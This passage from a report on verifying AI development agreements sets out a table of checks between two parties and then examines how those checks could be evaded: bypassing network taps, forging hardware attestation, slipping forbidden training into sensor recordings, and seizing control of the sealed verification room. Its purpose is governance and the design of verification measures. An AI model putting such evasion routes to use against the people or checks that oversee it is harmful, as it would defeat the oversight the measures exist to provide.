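A and B could combine the tools in this way, though nobody has tested the whole arrangement:

| Claim | Main check | Backup | Who must explain an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The data centre serves the filed model | Network taps hash all traffic, and both sides' computers re-run a random sample in a sealed room | B's undercover customers demand zero-knowledge proofs for the answers they received | A joint technical office |
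| 2. The model passed the agreed tests | The sealed room runs B's secret tests on the filed weights, and a panel of experts from both sides signs a verdict | A separate team interviews A's staff and repeats some tests without the model's safeguards | The expert panel |
| 3. No other large training run took place | Inspectors count chips, and current sensors and compute accounting cover the known sites | Whistleblowers and B's intelligence agencies look for undeclared work | B's own verification agency |

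The undercover customers' proofs back up the re-runs for claim 1 because, unlike the re-runs, they don't depend on the taps or the computers in the sealed room. If A bypassed the taps and served a different model, it would still be unable to produce valid proofs for those customers' answers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help check compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. B would still need the taps to learn which machines produced an answer, since the proofs don't show this.

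For claim 2, the experts write down the pass mark before the tests begin. They read the model's answers inside the sealed room, and only the verdict leaves it. This resembles the Gemini trial, except that A does not control the machine alone. The room should also run the model in the form that A's customers use, because a more heavily compressed copy might score lower.

Claim 3 depends heavily on how carefully inspectors set up the sensors. Kimpson found that a detector fails obviously if the recording of declared work leaves something out. When the recording had no examples of idle chips, the detector raised an alarm during 99.97% of declared idle time. B would notice these false alarms at once, but would not immediately notice forbidden training that A had slipped into the recording, so B's inspectors must still watch the recording being made.

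A and B could begin with chip counts, resident inspectors and whistleblower protections, which need the least new technology. They would add the taps and the sealed room once engineers from both sides had tried to defeat them. Until then, B would have to accept weaker evidence for claim 1, or A would have to switch off some of its chips. B should not rely on attestation from machines in A's own buildings while A can forge the reports with cheap physical attacks.

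The sealed room is the main weakness that claims 1 and 2 share. If A gained control of B's computer there, it could falsify both the re-runs and the test results. A second room with another manufacturer's chips would make this harder, but it would also hold another copy of A's weights.
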